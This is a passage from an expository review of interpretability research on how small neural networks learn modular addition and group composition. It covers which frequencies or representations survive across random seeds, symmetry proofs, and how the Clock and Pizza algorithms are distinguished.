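Covering all the frequencies also gives a lower loss for the same number of neurons. In networks that He and colleagues built by hand with 128 neurons of fixed strength, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

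### How far the equations carry over to real training

The proofs assume small starting weights, a squared activation, training on every possible pair, and an early stage in which the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The main experiments used ReLU, the AdamW optimizer and a standard initialization, so the proofs do not directly apply to them.

Squaring can stand in for ReLU because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and when the phases are evenly spread, the x terms cancel across neurons, leaving the symmetric part, half of |x|. To check this, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4% with x and x³, which have no symmetric part. Random guessing among the 23 possible answers would also score about 4%.

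The theory is only approximate for ReLU, the activation function people use, because ReLU does not keep the frequencies perfectly separate. A neuron that starts with one frequency also picks up weaker components at multiples of it, with about a ninth of the main strength at three times the frequency and a twenty-fifth at five times. The theory is exact for squared activation, but training with it is unstable because the few neurons that happen to start well aligned grow so much faster than the rest that they dominate the output.

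Leaving out some of the pairs disturbs the cancellation between frequencies. He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, which produced grokking. By about step 2,200 the network had memorized its training examples. Each neuron already had a leading frequency, but still carried noise at the others. Weight decay then removed most of that noise while the leading frequency kept growing, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose to about 95% by step 10,000. Here too the leading frequency emerges early, but the clean single wave depends on weight decay, which the growth equations leave out. (Some settings never get this far, and the network doesn't generalize.)

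### Why the candidates are waves

The analysis so far assumes that waves are the right pieces to split the weights into, which researchers knew from inspecting trained networks. Wang and colleagues instead derive this from the training data. They use tables, which they call probability signatures, of how often each combination of second input and label occurs for a given first input. These tables largely determine the gradient when the weights are small.

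For modular addition, the table for first input x describes a shift, because the label is always the second input moved x places round the circle. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, whereas shifting most other patterns turns them into different ones, as when a single spike at position 3 moves to another position. The waves are the common eigenvectors of all the shifts. Each wave can grow or shrink without turning into another, so the dynamics separate into frequencies.

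Wang and colleagues also applied this method to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers in binary and marks the digits where they differ. For XOR, the patterns that keep their form are lists of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis, rather than cosine waves. When the researchers trained networks on XOR, the neurons that grew did develop these patterns. The task and data thus determine which features a neuron can learn, and the starting weights determine which of these it does learn.

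Their network has separate weights for the two inputs. In their equations, the frequency that would reach infinity first dominates its neuron. This rule accounts for unequal magnitudes as well as misalignment. Weight decay sets a survival threshold that acts as a time limit, and if even the fastest frequency would take longer than that, the whole neuron fades away.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of forecast neuron by neuron. They gave a real 50-neuron network and the simplified equations the same starting weights, with addition modulo 7 as the task and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as the activation function. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those. There are only three possible frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The simplified equations can therefore forecast the frequencies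 of individual neurons in a small network trained on the full set of pairs, but this setting is much simpler than a network with 56 frequencies and incomplete data. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

### Survival in a network with an embedding

The neuron-by-neuron rule doesn't cover networks with a trainable embedding, where all neurons share one table and only a handful of frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues studied such networks experimentally in 2024, using an embedding of 128 numbers per input and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They measured each frequency's signal, which is its total squared strength in the embedding, and looked for early signs of which frequencies would survive.

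One study trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training examples. The share of runs in which a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of its initial signal. But different frequencies survived in different runs from the same embedding, so the embedding's starting values don't determine the outcome by themselves.

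Interventions on the signal suggest that it affects which frequencies survive. A frequency nearly always survived when Ding and colleagues raised it far above the average before training, and rarely survived when they lowered it far below. In another test, they built embeddings that contained two strong frequencies and almost nothing of the others. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer the two were in strength. Surprisingly, a frequency that had started near zero recovered in some networks. In the growth equations for separate neurons, a frequency with zero magnitude stays at zero, so those equations would make a large enough disadvantage at the start permanent.

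How fast a signal changed early in training was also a clue to whether its frequency would survive. Weight decay shrank all the signals at first, but the eventual survivors tended to shrink less over the first four steps. This resembles the role of alignment in the growth equations, where cos D sets the initial growth rate. A simple classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the frequencies survived. Modulo 59 there are 29 frequencies, and if three to five survive, always predicting that a frequency won't survive is right 83% to 90% of the time. The correlation and the interventions are therefore better evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

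Ding and colleagues found that the number of surviving frequencies depended on other settings besides embedding size. It increased with a larger modulus and decreased with stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, every frequency survived, but the network failed to generalize.

Ding and colleagues also found that frequencies in a shared embedding affect one another. Linear equations, in which each signal's rate of change depends on the other signals, closely reproduced the training curves. Some pairs of frequencies promoted each other's growth, while others slowed it. The researchers fitted these equations to completed training runs, so the equations describe the interactions but don't predict which frequencies will survive in a new run.

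## Are some seed-dependent choices more likely than others?

No one can yet predict which frequencies will survive in a new network with an embedding, but we can say how often each one survives across many seeds. If the modulus is prime, every frequency is equally likely to survive. The proof uses only a symmetry of the task, so it holds regardless of how the frequencies compete.

### Relabelling the numbers

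Suppose we are adding modulo 7 and we multiply every number by 3. The numbers 0 to 6 become 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. Correct sums stay correct. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 6 + 2 = 1, which is right because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

The same works for any prime p and any multiplier u from 1 to p − 1, which gives an argument in five steps:

1. Because p is prime, multiplying by u only reorders the numbers. It also preserves addition, since ua + ub = u(a + b). The full table of p² sums is therefore the same table after relabelling.
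2. Take any set of starting weights and make a copy in which each number a has the weights that ua had in the original, both as an input and as an answer. If the weights of all the numbers come independently from the same distribution, the copy is exactly as probable as the original.
3. Training applies the same rule to every number's weights, so the copy remains a reordered version of the original at every step.
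4. A wave cos(2πka/p) in the original becomes cos(2πkua/p) in the copy, so frequency k becomes frequency ku. For p = 7 and u = 3, frequency 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 6, the mirror image of 1.
5. For any two frequencies, some multiplier turns the first into the second. Every start that leads to the first therefore has an equally probable partner that leads to the second.

If networks with p = 113 learn four frequencies on average, each of the 56 frequencies should appear in one run out of 14.

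The argument also applies when the network trains on only part of the table, if every seed draws a new random split, because a relabelled split is as probable as the original. If all seeds share one split, some frequencies may have an advantage, because relabelling usually changes the pattern of missing pairs. A fixed order of examples can have the same effect. For example, the frequencies in the network trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973 reflected the order of its training data.

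### A proof for networks with one hidden layer

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives a symmetry argument that every frequency is equally likely to dominate a neuron. The argument covers one-hot networks with squared activation that train on the full table, with logits close to zero and weights of fixed total size. The initial magnitudes and phases have the same distribution for every frequency, and the growth equations have the same form. Within a neuron, the frequencies affect one another only through a single total, to which they all contribute in the same way. Swapping any two frequencies therefore leaves both the initial distribution and the equations unchanged.

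This version requires an odd modulus, but the modulus doesn't have to be prime. It applies to addition modulo 15, for example, where no multiplier turns frequency 1 into frequency 3. Even moduli are excluded because each has a frequency that is its own mirror image. For n = 30, this is frequency 15, which alternates between +1 and −1. That frequency has a sign but no adjustable phase, and its distribution is an open problem.

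The proof also shows that a neuron's final phase is uniformly distributed and independent of its frequency. The starting phase is uniform, and training rotates it by an amount that doesn't depend on where it started.

A single run of a one-hot network gives a large sample of frequencies, because the neurons develop almost independently. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* reports a network of 2,944 neurons that adds four numbers modulo 47. Its neurons were spread almost evenly over the 23 frequencies, with about 128 at each.

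Even when all frequencies are equally likely, a neuron may not settle on one. With squared activation, the proof shows that it does so with probability 1. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a single ReLU neuron can fail to settle. In the counterexample, the neuron starts out active for only one pair of inputs and pushes the answer in the wrong direction. Training reduces its activity to zero, and its weights then stop changing. At the construction's symmetric starting point, all (p − 1)/2 frequencies end up with equal strength. The failure to settle has a positive probability for every prime p from 5 upwards, but for large p a random start very rarely leaves a neuron active for just one pair.

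### Combinations of frequencies

When a network learns several frequencies, relabelling makes each frequency equally likely, but not necessarily each combination. Multiplying by u turns the pair (k, m) into (uk, um), which has the same ratio. For p = 113, relabelling sorts the 1,540 possible pairs of frequencies into 28 classes. All pairs in a class are equally likely, but some classes may be more likely than others.

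Some classes do the task better than others. For p = 59, frequencies 1 and 17 give the logit gap of 0.271 calculated earlier. Doubling both gives 2 and 34, and 34 is the mirror image of 25, so frequencies 2 and 25 give the same gap. Frequencies 1 and 2 give a gap of only 0.028, because both waves are still near their peak one place away from the correct answer. Doubling these gives 2 and 4, which have the same small gap.

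McCracken and colleagues counted how often networks learned each frequency over 100,000 seeds, once for modulus 89 and once for modulus 91. Both counts were uniform, with each frequency appearing about 10,000 times. There are 45 frequencies for modulus 91, so each network learned about 4.5 on average. The sampling error of each count is about 1%, so even a small difference between frequencies would have been visible.

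Combinations of frequencies were less evenly distributed. Modulo 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4, and those that had learned 7 were less likely to have learned 14. In each pair, one frequency is double the other. (The figure's caption also pairs 7 with 43, but the relation it gives holds for 42, because 2 × 42 is −7 modulo 91.) McCracken and colleagues explain that such frequencies raise the scores of the same wrong answers, which fits the small gap for frequencies 1 and 2.

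These results limit what a researcher can learn from one network's key frequencies. Knowing that a network uses frequency 42 doesn't help predict the next run, but knowing the ratios between its frequencies might.

### When the modulus has factors

For a composite modulus, only some multipliers reorder the numbers. Multiplying by 2 modulo 66, for example, merges numbers, because it sends both 1 and 34 to 2. The multipliers that reorder the numbers share no factor with 66 other than 1, and multiplying a frequency by one of them never changes the largest factor that frequency shares with 66. The 33 frequencies therefore fall into seven groups according to their largest shared factor, and relabelling can't turn a frequency from one group into one from another.

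| Largest factor shared with 66 | Frequencies | Different positions on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten, including 1, 5 and 7 | 66 |
| 2 | ten, including 2, 4 and 8 | 33 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 22 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 22 | 22 | 3 |
| 33 | 33 | 2 |

At frequency 22, the 66 numbers land on only three points, and all the numbers on one point leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Mathematicians call such a set a coset. Frequency 33 separates even numbers from odd ones, and frequency 6 groups numbers by their remainder when divided by 11. Together, the three remainders identify each number from 0 to 65, by the Chinese remainder theorem.

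McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with one or four hidden layers on addition modulo 66. In every architecture, the networks learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies. In a separate set of 500 seeds per architecture, networks that learned frequency 22 or 33 had substantially fewer neurons at that frequency than at others. Some cosets were also more common than others, and the researchers could not explain why.

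McCracken and colleagues had expected networks with a composite modulus to use the Chinese remainder theorem directly. Instead, the networks often learned just one frequency that fits the modulus, together with others that don't. This led the researchers to a broader account based on approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle.

The uniform counts for modulus 91 are consistent with the preference at 66, because relabelling permits differences between the groups but doesn't require them. The counts had to be uniform for the prime modulus 89, but they could have been uneven for 91, which is 7 × 13 and has exact cosets, as 66 does. One possible but untested reason that only 66 showed a preference is that some of the frequencies that fit it have only two or three positions on the circle, which may make them much easier to learn than those that fit 91, which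 have 7 or 13.

### Weak and strong universality

Before these large samples, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had asked how much networks share across seeds on a wider family of tasks, in which the network learns to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements that meets certain conditions. The numbers modulo n form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

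A group representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Irreducible representations are those that don't split into smaller ones. For addition modulo n, each frequency gives a representation that turns every number into a rotation by its angle on the circle.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine elements a and b in three steps:

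1. The embedding turns a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and adding up the diagonal of the result.

The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations, the score is twice the cosine in the Clock formula, so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

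They trained transformers and plain networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each. Two groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, two were the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and three were rearrangements of five or six objects. They concluded that every network used this algorithm, but that which representations it used varied with the seed.

Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles (here, the class of algorithm) but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They also took it as evidence against strong universality, in which the features and circuits match too.

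The evidence for a single algorithm was weaker in the hidden layer than elsewhere. On average, a few representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embedding and output weights for every group. But the products ρ(ab), which the algorithm depends on, explained only 8% to 17% of the variance in the hidden neurons. Even so, removing the products for the main representation in one S5 network raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

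*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) disputed which algorithm the networks learn. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits that use cosets. For permutations, one coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. If b moves the first object to the fourth place, and a moves whatever is in the fourth place to the third, then doing b then a moves the first object to the third. A network can identify the answer from a few facts of this kind without multiplying matrices.

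It is hard to tell from the weights which of the two readings is right. The rearrangements that move the first object to the third place form a coset, and the function that is 1 on this coset and 0 elsewhere is exactly a constant plus a pattern from one irreducible representation, the standard representation. A network that tracks such cosets would therefore also show this representation in its weights. Researchers can still study which representations appear in a network, and how often, without knowing which reading is right.

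### Fifty seeds on the rearrangements of five objects

S5 has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to every element. Chughtai and colleagues trained plain networks from 50 seeds and counted how often each representation appeared.

| Representation | Matrix size | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | among the two most common |
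| Standard | 4 × 4 | among the two most common |
| Standard times sign | 4 × 4 | less often |
| Two five-dimensional ones | 5 × 5 | each about as often as standard times sign |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | never |

The sign representation is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. It can only narrow 120 answers to 60, so a network needs at least one other representation. Most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than plain networks, despite having more parameters.

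Chughtai and colleagues had guessed that networks would learn the simplest representations that work, with size as a reasonable measure of simplicity. The smallest representations that give every rearrangement a different matrix are the two 4 × 4 ones, so they expected networks to learn nothing larger and the choice between the two to be arbitrary. But the networks commonly learned five-dimensional representations as well. They also learned the standard representation more often than standard times sign, the other 4 × 4 representation, even though the latter performs better for the same total weight. Smaller representations were still more common overall, but not as consistently as the researchers had predicted.

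Each of the six representations can have its own probability, because the only relabellings of S5 that preserve its rule amount to renaming the five objects, and this turns every representation into an equivalent version of itself. In A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects, swapping the names of two objects exchanges the two three-dimensional representations, so those two should be equally common if training meets the conditions of the symmetry argument.

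Under weak universality, the choice of features is somewhat arbitrary, but how arbitrary depends on the task. For a prime modulus, the choice is as arbitrary as it can be, because every frequency is equally likely. For S5, networks usually learn the sign and standard representations. In both cases, the features vary from run to run, but their distribution follows a regular pattern. Fifty runs give only a rough picture of that distribution, because a representation with a 5% chance of appearing in any given run would be absent from all 50 about 8% of the time.

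### Can the odds reverse?

The 2026 proof extends to all finite groups. It shows that, in its simplified setting, each neuron ends up with one irreducible representation, plus that representation's mirror image if the two differ. For groups in which the order of the two elements matters, such as S5, the proof doesn't establish how likely each representation is. But *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that larger representations dominated more neurons than smaller ones in experiments on the 24 rearrangements of four objects, which is the opposite of the trend in the S5 counts.

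The explanation given there is that larger representations have a head start. A representation with d × d matrices accounts for d² of the independent patterns in a neuron's weights, so it begins with a larger share of the random starting weights. Applied to S5, with its 120 elements, this gives the following average shares:

- sign: 1/120, or 0.8%
- standard, and standard times sign: 16/120 each, or 13%
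- each five-dimensional representation: 25/120, or 21%
- six-dimensional: 36/120, or 30%

By this measure, the representation that never appeared in the 50 runs had the largest head start, and the sign representation, one of the two most common, had the smallest.

The two experiments used different settings. The 2026 networks had one-hot inputs and a squared activation, and trained on the full table with weights of fixed size. Each neuron could settle on its own representation, so its starting weights mattered most. Chughtai and colleagues trained ReLU networks on only part of the table, with weight decay and trainable embeddings shared by all the neurons. Only a few representations survived in each of their networks, as with frequencies in modular addition.

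Weight decay may favour small representations, because they can achieve more with the same total weight. In the 2026 theory, a neuron with a 1 × 1 representation can raise the correct answer's score, relative to the average, about 2.4 times as much as a neuron with a 6 × 6 one. This can't be the whole explanation, since standard was more common than standard times sign even though it achieves less with the same weight. Changing the settings one at a time could show which of them reverses the odds.

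## Which hyperparameters change the kind of algorithm?

The settings can also change the steps a network carries out. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer, differing only in attention, on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 59. One version had ordinary attention, whose input-dependent weights help the Clock algorithm multiply coordinates. The other had every attention weight fixed at 1, so attention just added the two inputs. Both networks got every sum right, but the one with constant attention used a different procedure, which the researchers named the Pizza algorithm.

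### Averaging two points

The Pizza algorithm also places both inputs on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. In the earlier example of 8 + 6 modulo 12 at frequency 1, the inputs are at (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0), so the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433). Its angle from the centre is 210°, the average of 240° and 180°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2.

If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b, the general formula is:

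midpoint = cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The term in the last brackets is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The cosine in front of it moves this point towards the centre and, when negative, flips it to the opposite side. Opposite directions differ by 180°, which doubles to a full turn, so doubling the direction gives x + y in either case.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other sum's line form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

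After the doubling, the network compares x + y with the angle of each possible answer, as in the Clock algorithm. The midpoint's distance from the centre stays in the result as a factor. Since x − y equals 2πk(a − b)/p, the logits are:

logit(c) ≈ Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the key frequencies k

Without its first factor, this formula is the Clock formula with equal strengths. Constant attention makes the factor hard to avoid. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that treats both inputs alike equals cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y. If a network adds two points on a circle before its first nonlinear step, its hidden neurons receive sums of this kind.

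### How neurons double an angle

Doubling an angle takes a nonlinear operation, but an absolute value is enough:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation is rough, since at t = 210° the left side is 0.366 and the right side is 0.5. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). The products in the Clock algorithm are harder for ReLU neurons to compute.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how a whole layer of neurons gets a more accurate result. They trained the constant-attention transformer from 151 seeds and examined one network closely. Nearly every neuron had one main frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, as in the networks of He and colleagues. If φ is a neuron's input phase, s is half the sum of the input angles and z is the angle of the answer c, the neurons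 at one frequency together approximate this integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − z), for φ from −π to π

Each neuron contributes a curve's value at its own φ, so the layer approximates the area under the curve by adding up rectangles. At each of the network's four key frequencies, the neurons' sum came within 3% to 5% of the exact integral.

The other seeds mostly gave the same structure. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. Most networks had three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values, which fits the symmetry argument for prime moduli.

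### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The extra factor in the Pizza formula falls to zero when the two inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, the factor can be as small as 0.027, and it shrinks the correct answer's lead at that frequency proportionally.

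To see this weakness in a trained network, Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle of the embedding. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% and the ordinary one 100%. Extra circles help because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

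The constant-attention network also had a more specific remedy. Each of its three main circles came with a weaker one at twice the frequency. Numbers that are half a turn apart on the main circle are a full turn apart on the second, so they coincide there. The midpoint on the second circle already has the direction x + y, and it adds a term proportional to this to the logits:

−cos(x − y) cos(x + y − z)

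For opposite inputs, −cos(x − y) is 1, so the term supports the correct answer where the main circle fails. This support mattered little in the finished network, where removing the three weaker circles lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early in training because they help with the weak pairs, and that weight decay then shrinks them.

### Two measures for telling the algorithms apart

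To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings. For inputs a and b, it is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for a possible answer c with respect to each embedding, averaged over a set of triples (a, b, c).

In an exact Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients for a and b are identical and the measure is 1. In an exact Clock, the gradient for a points in the direction z − y and the gradient for b in the direction z − x. Their cosine similarity is cos(x − y), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

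Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. An exact Pizza gives the same correct logit for every pair with the same difference, so it scores 0.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
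|---|---|---|
| Exact Pizza formula | 100% | 0 |
| Constant attention (Model A) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Model B) | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Exact Clock formula | 0% | undefined |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of Models A and B.)

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock because every pair has the same correct logit, which makes both standard deviations zero. A real Clock has a score only because its logits deviate from the exact Clock formula. Correct logits that varied at random would also score close to 1, so a high value is good evidence against a Pizza but doesn't by itself show that the network is a Clock.

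Gradient symmetricity is less informative when attention is constant, because the hidden neurons then receive the sum of the inputs, apart from a direct path that carries the second input past the attention stage. In that case, a value near 100% is largely a result of the architecture and is weak evidence of what the network learned. When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

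They also fitted both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention network after isolating each of its three main circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock figure is high for a wrong formula because the two formulas overlap a great deal. *Grokking Can Be Steered* fitted Clock waves to artificial logits from an exact Pizza, and the waves explained 81% of the variance.

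### Attention and width

Zhong and colleagues then looked for the point at which one algorithm gives way to the other. They introduced a setting α, the attention rate, which blends the network's own attention weights M with a matrix J of ones:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Attention is constant when the attention rate α is 0 and ordinary when it is 1. The researchers trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, some with width 128 and others with widths from 32 to 512. Low rates led to the Pizza algorithm and high rates to the Clock. On a plot of attention rate against width, the boundary between the two algorithms was nearly a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock.

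Their explanation is that the algorithm depends on whether attention or the linear layers have more influence. Strong attention favours the Clock because it can supply the multiplication the Clock needs. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable because they output longer lists of numbers, while each attention weight is still a single number.

If this trend holds, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. The researchers tried a width of 1,024 at α = 1 and, after several attempts, obtained a network that is a Pizza by both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This supports the direction of the trend. But "width" in these experiments sets the embedding length, the number of hidden neurons and the size of each attention head together, so we can't tell which of them moves the boundary.

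Several other changes made little difference. The same two regions appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

The position of the boundary may depend on settings that Zhong and colleagues didn't vary. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at attention rates 0 and 1 with smaller batches, a different form of weight decay and 90% of the pairs. They averaged gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 triples, whereas Zhong and colleagues sampled 100. The networks at the two rates overlapped substantially on both measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, like McCracken and colleagues, argue that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm.

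### Between Clock and Pizza

Both measures are continuous, and some networks fall between the typical values. Zhong and colleagues report that distance irrelevance is usually 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock, but they used a cutoff of 0.6. A network that scores 0.5 could therefore be labeled a Clock by the usual range or a Pizza by the cutoff.

"The Clock and the Pizza" suggests that some intermediate networks are hybrids, in which some circles carry out the Clock algorithm and others the Pizza. This is possible because the logits are a sum over frequencies, and different frequencies can compute their terms with different algorithms. Each circle in a hybrid network therefore has to be classified separately.

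The label can also change during training. In one transformer with ordinary attention, the logits showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, but it gradually disappeared. The number of training steps can therefore also affect which algorithm a researcher finds.

Yip and colleagues found a different kind of intermediate case in their main network, which had constant attention. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's full logits, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. But when they isolated the part of each ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits from that part alone, and the Clock formula explained 85%.

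The difference comes from a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. These waves fill in the weak pairs the way the extra circles that Zhong and colleagues found do. The network therefore carries out the Pizza steps, but its logits look more like a Clock's. Its label depends on whether we classify it by its steps or its logits.

The 99% that Zhong and colleagues reported for the Pizza formula is consistent with this, because isolating a main circle removes the correction. But their complete network also had a low distance irrelevance of 0.17, so its correction must have been weak. This may be because they used a weight decay of 2, which would shrink the extra waves more than the 0.01 that Yip and colleagues used with the same optimizer. Training the same network at several values of weight decay would test this explanation.

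### Networks without clear circles

The neat division into two regions depends on which networks were plotted. Zhong and colleagues included only those that had reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs and had circular embeddings. To measure circularity, they took the four strongest principal components of the embedding, which are the main patterns of variation across the 59 numbers, and calculated how much of each component's strength lay at a single frequency. A network passed if the average across the four was at least 99.5%.

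Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers were circular, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The map of Clock and Pizza networks leaves out most of the deeper ones, so it may understate how much the number of layers affects the kind of solution.

Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers roughly along a line, and others along three-dimensional curves. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of what these networks compute to future work.

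The filter probably excludes some networks that use circles. If two circles are about equally strong and their directions in the embedding are not exactly perpendicular, a principal component can mix their frequencies. The network then fails the test even though its embedding consists entirely of circles. Yip and colleagues also found that all or nearly all neurons had matching frequencies in the 127 constant-attention networks, which suggests that wave-based solutions are common under at least some settings.

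Because of the filter, the map gives the likely algorithm only for a network that has turned out to be circular, and someone who knows only the settings can't tell in advance whether a network will be circular. If a third of the networks at some setting were circular and all of those were Pizzas, the map could guarantee a Pizza in only a third of runs.

The map also doesn't show how often two seeds disagree at the same setting. Each run had its own random attention rate, so the researchers compared nearby settings rather than repeating one setting many times. A clean region on the map suggests that seeds rarely disagree there, at least among circular networks. Near the boundary, the settings alone may not predict the algorithm.

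### Changing the learning rule

*Grokking Can Be Steered* compared learning rules on addition modulo 31. The baseline was the Adam optimizer with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. One alternative rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of the same size. Another was deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the correct answer and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. The researchers also tried replacing Adam with eight other optimizers.

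The learning rule strongly affected how many neurons the networks effectively used. By a measure based on the neurons' outgoing weights, the reference networks used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while networks trained with equal learning signals used about 254.

Several comparisons support the earlier conclusion that the kind of computation stayed the same:

- In the networks trained with the reference rule, equal learning signals or deep feedback control, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed. It was also above 0.97 for the eight other optimizers.
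- Adding the Pizza formula to a fit of the Clock formula explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variance in the logits. For artificial Pizza logits, it explained 19 points more.
- The logits of networks trained with different rules correlated at 0.427 to 0.467, about as closely as those of reference networks from different seeds (0.446).

These results rule out the Pizza algorithm more firmly than they establish a pure Clock. A correlation of 0.446 is a low standard, and two rules could differ in ways that the variation between seeds hides. The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the reference networks' logits and 42% with equal learning signals. Under deep feedback control it explained 90%, close to the 95% in Nanda's transformer. However, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair in the reference and equal-signal networks. The part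 of the logits it didn't explain correlated at only 0.235 between reference seeds, so there is little sign of a shared second algorithm.

The learning rule can determine whether a network learns a general method. Feedback alignment calculates learning signals with fixed random numbers in place of the network's own weights, and sign-SGD uses only the sign of each slope. Networks trained with either rule memorized the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on unseen ones for 15,000 passes through the data.

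The architecture in this study may also have made the Pizza algorithm unlikely. The networks received the two inputs joined into one list, so they had separate weights for each. Zhong and colleagues had found that plain networks with one hidden layer usually had a very high distance irrelevance, and were less often circular, when they joined the two embeddings instead of adding them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise found that networks that join their inputs and those that add them fall at nearly opposite ends of both measures.

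The reason lies in the phases. When a network adds the inputs first, each neuron applies the same weights to both, so all neurons at one frequency respond weakly to the same nearly opposite pairs. When it joins them, a neuron can have a different phase for each input:

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ) = 2 cos((x − y + φ − ψ)/2) cos((x + y + φ + ψ)/2)

Which pairs bring the first cosine on the right near zero now depends on φ − ψ, which can vary from neuron to neuron. Pairs that are weak for one neuron are strong for another, so the dependence on a − b can average out across the layer.

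Changing how a network combines its inputs had a much larger effect on these measures than changing its optimizer. But the optimizer comparison covered only networks that join their inputs. In a transformer close to the boundary between Clock and Pizza, changing the optimizer might still change which of the two algorithms it learns.

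## Are Clock and Pizza two algorithms or one?

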